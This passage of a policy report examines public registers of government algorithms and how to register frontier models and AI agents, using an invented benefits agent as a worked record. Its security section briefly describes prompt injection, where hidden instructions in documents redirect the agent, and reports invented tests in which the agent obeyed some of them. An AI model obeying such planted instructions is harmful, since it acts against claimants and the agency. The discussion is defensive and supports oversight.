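The participants therefore favoured two tiers of information. People affected by an algorithm would be told directly what it does, why the agency uses it and where to ask questions. Everything else would be available on demand. Britain's ATRS also has two tiers, a short description and a long one, but according to Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom*, both go into the central repository. The short description therefore can't help people who don't know the repository exists.

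Thirty-two people, chosen for their variety, can't represent the country, and they were predicting their reactions to a register that did not yet exist. The Government Digital Service lists a more recent evaluation of how well ATRS records increase public understanding and trust among its achievements for March 2026. That evaluation might have tested those predictions, but only a two-sentence summary appears to be public, and it contains no results. The summary describes an analysis of published records, which could show whether they are readable. To learn whether the records change anyone's trust, the service would have to survey people who had read them and people who had not, and compare their answers.

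Public awareness of AI in public services still seems low. IT Brief UK's *UK public sector races ahead with AI as trust lags* (2026) reports that 69% of 1,000 people surveyed did not know of any public service that used AI. The survey comes from Granicus, which sells software to governments, so it is only a rough guide.

*Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (ICTU, 2023) draws on 43 conversations with 50 people, in which an interviewer had them click through the Dutch national register. Only four of the conversations were with ordinary citizens. Some respondents knew that an agency had completed a privacy assessment but couldn't find it in the record, and began to doubt whether the register was complete. A poor record may therefore reduce trust. Respondents also pointed out that people with a problem usually know which organisation caused it but not what the algorithm is called, and even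 a good record is of little use to people who can't find it.

More trust isn't always good. Residents who believed Amsterdam's claim that Smart Check treated groups "more equally" would have trusted the model more than its pilot results justified. A useful evaluation of a register would test whether readers can tell a well-run system from a badly run one.

### The objection that registers make AI look settled

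*Dutch Comfort* (Cath and Jansen, 2021) replies to Floridi, who had praised the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers for presenting AI as an ordinary utility. Cath and Jansen saw this as the danger, because listing a parking system and a library chatbot beside descriptions of their safeguards makes AI look like a normal and harmless part of running a city. Residents can then discuss how well the city has documented a system, but the city has already decided to use it. Cath and Jansen call this a "just do it" culture, in which officials deploy first and ask for forgiveness later.

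"Dutch Comfort", named for the consolation that "things could be worse", also criticizes city registers for covering only the city's own systems. Amsterdam listed a camera system that monitored whether people kept their distance during the pandemic, but not the police's facial recognition trials in the same locations. Residents might reasonably have assumed that the register showed every system in use there.

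Defenders of registers accept some of this. An interior ministry official told Digital Government that registration is "just the starting point" for a discussion that should include whether to discontinue certain systems. Amsterdam's staff say they begin by asking whether the city should want a system at all. Floridi had himself written that transparency might not be enough to build trust, and that residents should help plan AI services. Gavin Freeguard of the campaign group Connected by Data told the Open Government Partnership that civil society groups can interpret British records for the public, but he did not think the ATRS was enough to earn trust.

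Cath and Jansen thought registers would probably never include the most sensitive systems. That was too pessimistic, since Amsterdam later listed Smart Check. But the city has not changed its favourable description of that model since the pilot failed, which supports their broader argument. The defenders' answer would be more convincing if agencies published records while still deciding whether to use a system and kept the records of those they rejected, so that residents could see that the discussion sometimes ends with a system being rejected.

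### Which reader to write for

The Dutch interior ministry wants agencies to write their records for citizens. De Troya and colleagues cite Rotterdam's auditors, who couldn't tell whom the city's register was meant to inform. Nieuwenhuizen recommends writing for intermediaries, such as oversight authorities and watchdogs, if the aim is to hold agencies to account from outside.

The evidence on public interest supports that advice. Most people will look for information only after a decision has gone against them, and by then many will need help from an adviser, a campaign group or an ombudsman. A resident who finds a gap in a record can only ask about it, but a Dutch municipality has to cooperate when a municipal ombudsman investigates.

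Agencies can also ask such readers to check a draft. Justid, a Dutch justice agency, asked the Open State Foundation to analyse its first two records (Open State Foundation, 2023). The foundation had no part in running Justid's algorithms, but it was not a complete outsider, since it also advised Amsterdam and the national register.

Meijen and Gujela argue that registers must be meaningfully transparent, including to non-experts, if administrations want them to strengthen public trust. Cath and Jansen point out that the work of turning transparency into accountability often falls to a few "underfunded and overburdened" experts. In the Avola study, the ombudsman's staff added less to the maps than anyone else. One of them thought the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power" and was more interested in how a decision affected the resident than in how the system worked.

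That last objection is a reason to change what a record contains, not who it is for. An ombudsman investigating a refused benefit would probably learn more from the number of complaints, the errors staff had corrected and the full impact assessment than from a description of the software. Residents need much less information, but they shouldn't have to search for it. The municipality could state in each refusal letter that the caseworker used Avola, and explain how to challenge the decision and contact the ombudsman.

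## Deciding what to register when the system is a general-purpose model or an agent

Avola does one job for one municipality, so an official can describe its purpose, its data and the people it affects in a single record. Most register forms are designed for systems like this. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, doesn't fit them well. The same model can tidy an email, write code and summarise a claimant's medical history, and staff find new uses without telling anyone. Amsterdam's record for ChatAmsterdam, for instance, doesn't show what staff use the assistant for.

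An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools, with limited human direction. Nobody writes its steps down in advance, so an official can't copy them into a form. An agent that can choose among six actions at each of ten steps has 6<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 million, possible sequences of actions in a case.

### Five things an agency could register

| Unit | Example | What readers would learn | What they still wouldn't know |
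|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One version of Claude | Which agencies depend on it | What any of them does with it |
| Product licence | Microsoft Copilot for 100 users | The supplier and the possible number of users | Whether staff use it, and for what |
| Deployment | A chatbot set up to answer questions from one department's guidance | Who can use it, what it can read and what it can do | What each user asks of it |
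| Use | Summarising medical evidence in disability claims | Whom it affects, and at what point in a decision | Which other uses share the same model and its faults |
| Run | An agent's work on one claim | What the agent read and did | Whether other claimants had the same experience |

A deployment here means a model or product as one agency has set it up, including its instructions, its users, the data it can read and the actions it can take.

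The number of records depends heavily on the unit chosen. Suppose a department gives an AI office assistant to 10,000 staff, who each use it five times a day on 220 working days a year, and 300 teams each find four regular uses for it. The register would have one record if the unit were the licence agreement, 1,200 if it were the regular use, and 11 million a year if it were the individual run. The department couldn't publish the runs because they would contain personal details, but an auditor or a claimant with a complaint might need to see some of them.

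A list of models is most useful when something happens to one of them. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counted 25 mentions of Anthropic's Claude in the US federal inventory, mostly from the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. By then, the Trump administration had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software. Anyone who wanted to know which services the order would disrupt could start with those 25 mentions. However, the inventory form has a field for the vendor's name but none for the model, so a reader could easily miss another company's product that runs on Claude.

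### One product in two American files

The US federal inventory lists uses of AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as "the specific scenario in which AI is designed, developed, procured, or used" to help an agency do its work. OMB thought it "impracticable" to require a separate record for every use of off-the-shelf commercial AI, so it lets agencies report 20 common tasks collectively, including drafting documents, summarising long reports, sorting incoming email, writing code and unlocking phones by facial recognition.

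For each task, the agency enters yes or no, the product's name and a rough number of licences or users. OSHRC, a small commission that hears workplace safety disputes, reported in its *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025) that it edits images or other public affairs material with "Microsoft 365 apps" and has 1–100 users. The US International Trade Commission had no other uses to report, so its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) consists entirely of a table like this, in which Copilot transcribes meetings, sorts email and writes first drafts. A reader can't tell whether one employee has a licence or a hundred do, or whether any drafts end up in the commission's trade rulings.

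These files cover the most widespread AI in the federal government. An OMB official quoted in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* said more than three quarters of the main federal agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. According to *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, 37 of the 45 agencies in the off-the-shelf file named Microsoft Copilot, and OMB did not ask them about the data involved or the oversight of its use.

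The study also found that 86.7% of agencies reported using commercial AI to summarise long reports in 2025, up from 39.0% a year earlier. Some of that rise probably comes from the new format. In 2024 the question was attached to individual records, whereas in 2025 an agency could answer yes once for all its offices.

Copilot is also in the main inventory, where GovExec counted 102 uses that run on some version of it. Agencies seem to have differed on which uses belong in which file. The HHS civil rights office filed individual records for pilots of ChatGPT and Copilot, according to FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’*. Staff use ChatGPT in investigations to explain legal concepts and find patterns in court rulings about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A less careful office could have entered the same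 work as "summarizing the key points of a lengthy report".

OMB guards against this by requiring a high-impact use to have its own record, even if the product is off the shelf. But a use is high-impact only if the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, thought it would be much easier to establish whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

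An officer might refuse a benefit claim after reading a Copilot summary of the 60-page case file, and the summary may have left out the one medical letter that mattered. The agency can still maintain that the officer's judgment was the principal basis for the refusal, and report the summary as a "yes" in the off-the-shelf file.

### Chatbots in the Canadian and British registers

Each record in Canada's AI Register describes one organisation's version of a system, which comes close to describing a deployment. Das and colleagues found that language models and generative AI were among the capabilities departments reported most often. Several departments, including Indigenous Services, Library and Archives Canada and Shared Services Canada, have adopted or adapted CANChat, the broadcasting regulator's assistant. Separate records make sense here because the same software could make very different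 mistakes when searching library catalogues than when searching files on services for First Nations.

Readers of the Canadian register need a way to connect such records, though. They can see that Microsoft is the vendor of 46 systems, but those systems may not use the same model. The fields that Das and colleagues describe include the developer and the vendor but not the model. If a model turned out to mistranslate French legal terms, a reader could not use the register to list the departments affected.

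Each record in the British ATRS is meant to cover one tool. Under the scope rule, a public chatbot needs a record, but an internal assistant or agent may not. Visitors can filter the repository by capabilities such as forecasting, planning or "creation", but not by whether a tool is an agent or uses a language model, so they would have to read the records to find out. The government doesn't centrally track which models departments use, so it has no other list to check the records against.

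### The agents that US agencies are trying out

OMB's 2025 form added an option to label a system "agentic AI" and dropped the question about whether a system could act without direct human involvement. FedScoop reports that agencies across the federal government had called only a handful of uses agents a year earlier, and that HHS alone now listed several. These agents were still a small part of the department's inventory.

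| System | Task | Stage | In the 2025 inventory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Works through large amounts of research and writes reports | Pilot | Yes |
| Agent at the Health Resources and Services Administration | Helps with responses to freedom-of-information requests | Pre-deployment | Yes |
| Agent at the National Institutes of Health | Answers staff questions about ethics policies | Pre-deployment | Yes |
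| State Department agents | Help-desk work, research, scenario planning and whatever staff build for themselves | Project began in July 2026 | Began after its release |

The CDC's record has more substance than many. It cites an internal study in which 94% of prompts led to "successful, high-quality reports", most of them within 30 minutes. The figure's usefulness depends on who judged the reports and whether they checked the facts and references, since a fluent report with an invented finding could otherwise pass as high quality.

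The freedom-of-information agent matters more than routine office software because most of what the public knows about harmful government algorithms came from information requests and leaks. If the agent searches for documents as well as drafting replies, it could miss one that the requester has no way of knowing about. The agency should at least test it on old requests for which staff have already found all the documents.

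Filtering OMB's public file for the agentic label would give a poor count of agents. The guidance lists the AI classification as "multiple choice" and marks other questions "select all that apply", so agencies apparently have to pick one answer, and an agent built on a language model could reasonably go under "generative AI". Other systems do an agent's work but aren't called agents. *New TMF investments* (Will, 2026) describes only the State Department's project as agentic, but it also reports that the Agriculture Department is getting $10 million for a platform that will use AI to identify projects eligible for the quickest environmental review. The department expects to process about 78% of fast-track applications in "near real time", whereas reviews used to take weeks or months.

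That project will cost $17.3 million, from a federal fund for modernising technology, and is meant to save more than 100,000 staff hours a year. One of OMB's 20 collective tasks is "managing and prioritizing internal service or help desk tickets using AI", so the department might be able to report the help-desk part of the project with a single "yes". Employees will also be able to build their own agents, which matters for registers because an agent built in an afternoon could be in use for months before the next yearly inventory.

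The department has promised that a person will review every automated decision. To check this, outsiders would need figures on individual runs, such as how many decisions the agents made and how many of those staff rejected. Other agencies may find it hard to promise the same. In October 2026 an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

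None of these agents is known to decide benefit claims, so the benefits agent in the next part is hypothetical, though current models can do each of its steps.

### Trying the units on three systems

#### An office assistant for all staff

A licence record for the assistant would contain little more than a product name and a number. It would not show whether the assistant could read only what staff pasted into it or could search every case file in the department. A deployment record would include this information, which is probably the most important fact about the tool for the people in those files.

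A register of uses would have 1,200 records in the example above. Most would be about minutes and emails, and many would be out of date within months. But a few would matter a great deal. If managers tell a disability benefits team to start each case from the assistant's summary of the medical evidence, claimants have good reason to want that on record. The deployment record should therefore list any use that has become a regular part of handling cases about members of the public, but not one that a single officer has tried once.

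#### A chatbot for the public

GOV.UK Chat answers questions from the guidance on the British government's website. People could ask it about passports, tax, benefits or starting a business, so it makes sense to file one record for the whole system rather than one for each subject. AgPal Chat, a Canadian agricultural chatbot, draws on information about more than 400 government programmes and services, according to Das and colleagues. One record is enough for it too, because its users, source material and type of error are much the same throughout.

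If the chatbot's operator replaced the underlying model, the deployment would be the same but the answers might change, so the operator should update the record and give the date of the change. If the operator let the chatbot open people's tax accounts, it should file a new record, because a chatbot that had only read public guidance could now reveal one person's income to another.

A register should cover any chatbot that an agency directs people to for answers, whoever runs it. RealFood.gov, an HHS website that promotes the government's dietary advice, encourages visitors to put their health questions to AI and links directly to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. FedScoop found that HHS had listed "xAI gov" in its inventory among its commercial products for drafting documents and managing social media posts. The link on the website was not in the inventory. HHS could argue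 that it has only linked to another company's service, as it might link to a newspaper article, and has not deployed Grok. But it is sending people to a particular chatbot for health advice, and visitors may well assume that the department has checked the answers.

#### An agent that prepares benefit decisions

Suppose an agent reads each claim, asks the claimant for missing evidence and drafts a decision for an officer to sign. An agency that registers AI by use could split this work into three entries: extracting information, sending letters and drafting documents. Each sounds minor, and the last is on OMB's list of tasks for collective reporting.

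The split would also make the agent look more accurate than it is. Say it reads 98% of claims correctly, makes the right request for evidence in 95% and drafts 97% of decisions correctly given what it has in front of it. If the mistakes are independent, the share of claims with no mistake is

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.903

If the steps were independent, nearly 10% of claims would contain at least one mistake, although no single step goes wrong in more than 5%. In practice the steps affect each other. An agent that misreads a claim is more likely to ask for the wrong document, and a claimant who can't supply it may be refused. The agency should therefore register the whole agent and report how often complete cases go wrong.

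A record of the model would be of little help when an agent handles claims, because the same model could be used in an agent that can only save a draft and in one that can send a refusal. Claimants also couldn't learn from a published record what happened in their own case, and would need the log of the agent's run.

### The case for registering deployments

Deployments are the best unit for a public register. All three systems fit into a manageable number of records, and each record can show who uses the system, what it can read and what it can do. An agency should file a new record when it gives a system a new group of users, a new kind of data or a new power to act, and update the existing record when it changes the model or the instructions. When several departments adopt the same chatbot, each department should have its own record that includes the model's name.

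Deployments are also easier to find than uses, because somebody has to set them up. An IT team creates the accounts, connects the data and grants permission to send letters or change files. An auditor could compare those permissions with the register and find systems that are not registered. A new use may leave no such trace, since an officer only has to type a different question.

Existing records aren't quite adequate for such a comparison. A US federal information system needs a security approval called an authority to operate, and the inventory form asks whether each AI use has one. *Palimpsestic Accountability* found that agencies answered this question in only 46.0% of the 2025 records that required an answer. The Interior Department changed its answer from yes to no for 52 systems that the researchers could match across the two years. An approval can also cover a much larger system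 that includes the AI as only one part. Agencies would have to link each approval to the AI deployments it covers before an auditor could rely on the list.

There is a serious argument for registering uses instead of deployments. Harm to people comes from what an agency does with a system, and the same assistant, with the same settings, can summarise a canteen survey or an asylum interview. For this reason, British, Canadian and American rules all depend on a system's effect on people. Under a deployment rule, an agency could file one record for "a general-purpose assistant for staff" and never mention the asylum interviews. The State Department could put thousands of staff-built agents under one record for the platform.

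That objection is strong enough to rule out a register of deployments alone. Each record should also list the regular uses that affect members of the public. An agent that an employee builds should get its own record once colleagues use it for such work, or once it can act on somebody's case without first getting approval. Agencies would still have to find out what their staff do, and American experience is discouraging. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that some offices are unsure what to report and in how much detail. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some required information about risk management.

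Registering deployments is better than registering uses because many agencies will get the list of uses wrong. If an agency forgets to list asylum interviews, the deployment record will still show that the assistant has access to asylum files, and a reader can ask why. A register of uses would have no entry to prompt that question. Neither approach would catch an officer who pastes an interview into a chatbot on a personal phone.

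## Writing a record for an AI agent

The hypothetical benefits agent from the previous section can show how well an existing register form works for an agent. All names and numbers are made up. A national benefits agency pays a disability grant and receives about 4,000 claims a month. Its agent runs on Example-5, a general-purpose model from Example AI, and an officer signs or changes each decision the agent drafts. Each time the agent asks a claimant for missing evidence, the agency's claims system starts a 28-day clock and closes the claim if the claimant hasn't replied by the end.

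Some real plans are more ambitious. The UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* describes agents that would update the address on a person's driving licence and register them with a new doctor. These agents could be available across the country from late 2027.

### Filling in the British form

The agent influences decisions and writes to the public, so the ATRS would cover it. The table shows the most relevant fields.

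| ATRS field | Invented entry | What a reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's role | Example AI supplies the model, and our digital team built the agent | Which of the two can change what |
| Human decisions and review | An officer approves or changes every draft | Whether an officer sees the letters before they go out |
| Frequency and scale | About 4,000 claims a month | How many letters the agent could send in a day if it went wrong |
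| Appeals and review | Claimants can ask for a review within a month | How often reviews succeed |
| System architecture | A diagram linking the agent to the claims system | What the agent can change there |
| Model version | Example-5 | Which release of Example-5 |
| Model performance | Drafts matched officers' decisions in 94% of past claims | Results since launch |
| Data used to develop the model | Unknown (supplier did not share) | What the agent can open while it works |
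| Risks | Officers may rely too much on drafts | Whether they do |

This record is better than many real ones. A careful official could put most of the missing information into the longer text fields. The model answer in the guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, describes a fictional school admissions tool whose owner counts overridden decisions and successful appeals. But an official could leave out everything in the right-hand column and still file a complete record, so most of these gaps are what Das and Guha call structural omissions.

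The data section is the part of the form least suited to agents. It covers the data used to build the model, which an agency that rents a commercial model usually can't find out. The form also has a field for the model's input, but an agent can fetch information itself, so a list of what staff give it may leave out much of what it can open.

The entry on human review is true but misleading, because a claimant who misses the agent's letter can lose the claim before any officer has looked at it. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* has a similar case study. Its agent is meant only to draft replies and route cases, but some of those steps automatically mark a case as closed in the ticketing system, so some clients get incomplete service. A record should therefore describe what each of an agent's actions triggers, which a list of its tools wouldn't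 show.

### What agent developers disclose

An agency that wants to fill these gaps will look first to its supplier's documents. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents. They found nothing public for 17% of the entries (227 of 1,350). For the eight fields on safety and testing, the share was 56% (135 of 240). That share was 66% for agents sold to organisations for office work, the kind a government department would most likely buy.

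Several of these gaps would affect the benefits agency directly:

- For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests.
- Four had no documented way for a user to stop them, although they could run on their own. On some office platforms, the only option was to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment.
- Twelve gave users no way to monitor usage, or only a notice when they reached a limit.

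Staufer and colleagues used only public information up to the end of 2025 and didn't test the agents, so a missing entry doesn't mean the agent lacked that safeguard. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four developers sent substantive comments. A government agency can ask for more in its contract, but it would be wise to build its own stop control and keep its own counts, since it can't assume the product does either.

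Researchers and governments have already proposed most of the fields an agent's record needs. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) suggested an "agent card" listing an agent's tools, permissions and lifetime, how many people it can affect and how easily a person can oversee it. Government of Canada guidance tells departments to document the data, tools and actions an agent can use, and to keep a "kill switch" outside the agent. In June 2026 Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced extra standards for agents. The Australian Government's *Agentic AI addendum statements* require agencies to make a person accountable for an agent's decisions, and advise them to set rules for what the agent may remember.

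Another common suggestion is to record a single autonomy level. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a proposal by Werbach to register an agent's function, deployer, data permissions and autonomy classification. The autonomy classification would be of little use to claimants, and a list of actions is clearer. The benefits agent sends letters on its own but can't decide a claim, so any single level would hide one of those facts. In the Index, the coding agent Claude Code covers four of the five levels, depending on its settings.

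### Choosing the new fields

A new field belongs in the record only if someone outside the agency has a use for it, the agency can find out the answer, and publishing the answer wouldn't help attackers too much. The most likely attackers are people who claim money they aren't owed and people who hide instructions in documents, hoping the agent will follow them (prompt injection).

| Field | Who would use it | Can the agency know it? | What an attacker could gain | Decision |
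|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Auditors tracing a fault across departments | Yes, but only on the supplier's word | The same model to practise on | Publish |
| Tools and data it can reach | Claimants, privacy regulators | Yes, from its permissions | A list of targets | Publish the kinds, restrict system names |
| Actions it may take alone | Claimants and their advisers | Yes, if staff trace the consequences | Little | Publish |
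| Points where a person must approve | Advisers, lawyers | Yes | Which claims get lighter checks | Publish the points, restrict rules for extra checks |
| Spending and volume limits | Auditors | Yes | How much to attempt | Publish that limits exist, restrict the figures |
| Logs kept | Claimants with a complaint, courts | Yes | Where to find personal data | Publish contents and retention, restrict location |
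| How staff stop it | Auditors, legislators | Yes, after a drill | A way to shut down the service | Publish who can stop it and how fast, restrict the method |
| The agency's own tests | Researchers, auditors | Yes | Known weaknesses | Publish results, restrict test documents and unfixed flaws |
| Monthly figures | Journalists, ombudsmen | Mostly, though reversals come late | Little | Publish |

Whether to publish the version number is a close decision. An attacker who knows the exact release could rent the same model and try hidden instructions until one worked. But an attacker without that information could try several recent releases at little extra cost, while an auditor needs the exact release to tell which departments a fault affects. The British guidance describes obscurity as a weak defence against cyberattacks, which seems right here.

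Limits are different because the exact figure can help someone disrupt the service. If the agent could send at most 400 letters a day, somebody who knew this could file enough fake claims to use up the allowance and delay letters to real claimants. Auditors should see the figure, but the public record should mark it "withheld: security", in line with the British policy on exempt fields.

The agency's record should drop the field for the model's training data, because the usual answer would be "unknown" and a link to the developer's documentation is more useful. The agent's full instructions would help researchers, but they would also help anyone writing a hidden instruction to get around them. Auditors should have the full text, while the public record needs only a summary and the date of the last change.

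The third is a public identifier for every running copy of the agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) compares such identifiers to aircraft tail numbers, which investigators can use to find an aircraft's maintenance records. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could use these identifiers to target particular agents and their users. The public record should instead have one lasting identifier for the whole deployment. The agency can print a separate run number on each claimant's letter, so a claimant who complains can ask for the log of that run.

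Some people still need access to information that the public can't see. Chan and colleagues distinguish between totals, records without names, and records that identify people. The agency could publish totals, give approved researchers logs without names, and let an ombudsman see one person's full log when investigating a complaint.

### The completed record

The agency would add these entries to the ATRS fields. They show the record as of early March 2027, after the first full month of use.

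| New field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Example-5, release of 3 November 2026, on Example AI's own servers. We have fixed the version. |
| Tools and data | Reads claim forms, medical letters and earlier claims for this grant. Writes letters and draft decisions. Has no access to tax records. |
| Actions it may take alone | Sends up to two evidence requests per claim. Each starts a 28-day clock, and our system closes the claim if there is no reply. |
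| Human approval | An officer must sign every award and refusal. No officer checks evidence requests or closures. |
| Limits | Cannot make payments. Has a daily limit on letters (figure withheld: security). |
| Logs | Documents opened, letters sent, drafts and officers' changes, kept for six years. The agent remembers nothing from one claim to the next. |
| Stopping it | Any duty manager can stop it. A drill in January took eight minutes. Staff then handle claims by hand. |
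| Our tests | In 500 past claims, 470 drafts matched the final decision and 30 claimants would have received a needless evidence request. The agent followed hidden instructions in 3 of 100 test documents. Officers caught 40 of 50 deliberately wrong drafts. |
| February figures | 4,000 runs, 160 overrides, 2 decisions reversed so far, no known incidents. |

The field on human approval is worth having because filling it in should make an official uncomfortable. Someone drafting the entry before launch might well ask why the system can close a claim that no officer has read.

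*Law at the Speed of AI* points out that the EU's registration duty doesn't tie a system's behaviour to its record. This record would have the same weakness, because the agent could have permissions that nobody wrote down. The agency could reduce this risk by generating the lists of tools and actions directly from the agent's permission settings and having an official describe the consequences.

The monthly figures need definitions. A run is the agent's work on one claim. An override is a draft whose outcome an officer changes, so correcting a spelling mistake doesn't count. A reversed decision is one that the agency or a tribunal changes in response to a challenge. The agency should count it under the month of the original decision, so February's total may keep rising until the autumn. Incidents include any action outside the agent's permissions, any disclosure of personal data to the wrong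 person, and any fault that makes a claimant lose money or a claim.

A low override rate is ambiguous, because officers may be signing whatever they receive. The test with deliberately wrong drafts helps to interpret it. Officers caught 80% of those drafts. If they catch real mistakes at the same rate, and all 160 overrides corrected real mistakes, the agent made about

160 ÷ 0.8 = 200

wrong drafts in February, and officers signed about 40 of them. This is a rough estimate, since planted mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. But it gives an auditor a reason to re-examine a sample of February's decisions, which neither the override rate nor the two reversals would do alone.

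### Linking to the developer's system card

A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. The agency should link to it, because the developer can run tests that no benefits office could. The link should come with a short explanation of how far the card applies:

> Example AI's system card for Example-5 (October 2026) does not identify the release we use. Example AI tested the model without our instructions, tools or claims data. We used its results on hidden instructions to plan our own tests. *(Invented entry.)*

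It can be hard even to tell which release a card covers. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5. OpenAI's card refers to "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but doesn't specify which of the dated releases available to customers, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, produced the results. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final release, but some of its figures for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards. Reporting the highest figure is cautious, but it doesn't describe the model that customers get.

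A record should name the company hosting the model as well as the developer, because two departments could use the same model through different hosts and get different answers. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, runs OpenAI models with a default content filter that OpenAI's own service doesn't apply.

Even a card for the right release would leave out what the agency added. Chan and colleagues note that copies of the same system can have different tools and behave differently depending on their instructions. An agent built on a model that scores well on general safety tests may still request letters that disabled people have already sent. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific cards in only four of their 30 cases, and they warn that documents about the model alone may falsely reassure buyers. Those four cards cover the developers' own products, so the benefits agency would still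 have to test the agent it built.

### When the supplier changes something without notice

The record can also become wrong without anyone at the agency changing the agent. Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change in a system's behaviour that the provider hasn't publicly linked to a named version and date. The provider may have changed the model itself or something around it, such as a safety filter, the provider's hidden instructions or the rules that route requests to different models.

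A review of the public documents and services of nine model providers found that all nine used version names and five documented a way to stay on a fixed version. But many customers use an alias, a general name that the provider can point at newer models. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Only two providers published a central list of which version each alias pointed to. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the safety evaluation.

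This seems technically possible. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a content hash, a code calculated from its files that changes if the files do. The study is limited, however, because one researcher did the scoring, which a co-author then audited, and because the results show what outsiders can verify rather than how often providers make silent changes.

Keeping the model version fixed, as the invented agency did, is worthwhile but doesn't cover filters and other parts around the model. The agency also needs a notice clause in its contract and regular tests of its own. It should get written permission to publish the test results, because six of the nine providers had terms that banned benchmarking or might discourage it.

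Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for providers. A large change in abilities or refusals would require a new safety evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documents, and a change to a component such as a filter would require a notice within a fixed time. An agency can adapt these to its own record:

| Event | What the agency should do |
|---|---|
| The model, version, host or a supplier's filter changes | Publish a new version |
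| The agency changes the instructions, approval points or limits | Publish a new version |
| A regular test crosses a threshold set in advance | Publish a new version with a warning, then investigate |
| An incident harms a claimant or exposes personal data | Publish a new version |
| The agent gets a new group of users, a new kind of data or a new power to act | File a new record and link it to the old one |
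| Staff correct a contact address or add monthly figures | Log the edit, with no new version |

Government of Canada guidance likewise tells departments to reassess an agent's risks when its tools, data, permissions or scope change. It doesn't include a trigger based on test results, the only one in the table that can detect an unannounced change.

To set the test threshold, the agency can start from its 30 needless evidence requests in 500 past claims, or 6%. If the number varied only by chance, its standard deviation would be

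√(500 × 0.06 × 0.94) ≈ 5.3

Three standard deviations above 30 is 46, so a result above 46 would rarely be due to chance. The agency should replace some of the 500 test claims from time to time, or staff may end up tuning the agent to them.

### Six months of changes

The timeline follows the invented record from launch. The agency runs its test on the first Monday of each month.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the agency does to the record |
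|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The agent starts work | Publishes version 1 |
| 3 February | The team gets a new mailbox | Logs a correction |
| 3 March | Example AI tightens a safety filter without notice. The filter now blocks some medical letters that mention self-harm, and the agent treats them as missing. | Nothing, because it doesn't know |
| 5 April | The monthly test finds 60 needless evidence requests, up from 30. Managers pause the letters and the 28-day clocks. | Publishes version 2 with a warning |
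| 14 April | Staff trace the fault to the filter and find nine wrongly closed claims, which they reopen. From now on, an officer reads any blocked letter and must approve every closure. | Publishes version 3 with the cause, the incident and the new approval point |
| 7 June | The agent gets access to tax records | Files a second record and marks the first as replaced |
| 5 July | June's figures are ready | Adds them to both records, split at 7 June |

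The agent handled about 4,300 claims between 3 March and 5 April. The share of claims with a needless request had risen by six percentage points, so about 260 people received a letter asking for something they had already sent. A weekly test would have caught the fault on 8 March, after about 660 claims and 40 such letters.

Version 3 needs to give both 3 March, when the change took effect, and 5 April, when the agency noticed it. If it gave only the later date, a claimant who received a strange letter in March would have no reason to connect it with the fault.

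The British process would probably be too slow for this. The guidance recommends reviewing records every few months, and the central ATRS team checks each record before uploading it. The warning in version 2 would be of little use to claimants if it appeared in May. A named official at the agency should be able to publish an urgent warning the same day. The lawyers and the central team can then check the full text afterwards.

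## Whether extending registers to frontier systems is worth it

A real agency could publish a record like the one for the invented benefits agent, but it would have to write it, update it and test the agent behind it. The case for requiring such records depends on four claims:

1. Public bodies use frontier models and agents in ways that affect people.
2. Outsiders can't see that use.
3. A record would show it cheaply.
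4. Somebody would act on the record.

The case needs all four, and the last is the weakest.

### The four claims

Most of the main US federal agencies have given a major chatbot to thousands of employees, but effects on the public are harder to show. Most of this use is office work, and none of the government agents described earlier is known to decide benefit claims. Waiting until one does could be reasonable if office tools did not already handle material from the public. *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, by Privacy International, describes Consult, a British government tool that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and sorts responses to consultations. If Consult put an unusual objection in the wrong group, ministers might never learn that anyone had raised it. That risk is a good reason to keep a record for Consult, but not for an assistant that tidies the same team's emails. The extension should therefore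 cover only systems that handle people's cases or submissions, or that can act outside the agency.

Consult also counts against the second claim, because a campaign group could name both the tool and its model without a frontier register. Governments like to announce AI projects, and the ATRS already covers tools that significantly influence decisions about people. But governments tend to announce the projects ministers are proud of. Contract notices may not fill the gap. According to Privacy International, British officials call their partnerships with AI companies "collaborations" rather than procurement, and a collaboration may not produce a contract notice. Asking ministers doesn't help much either, because they have no central list of models.

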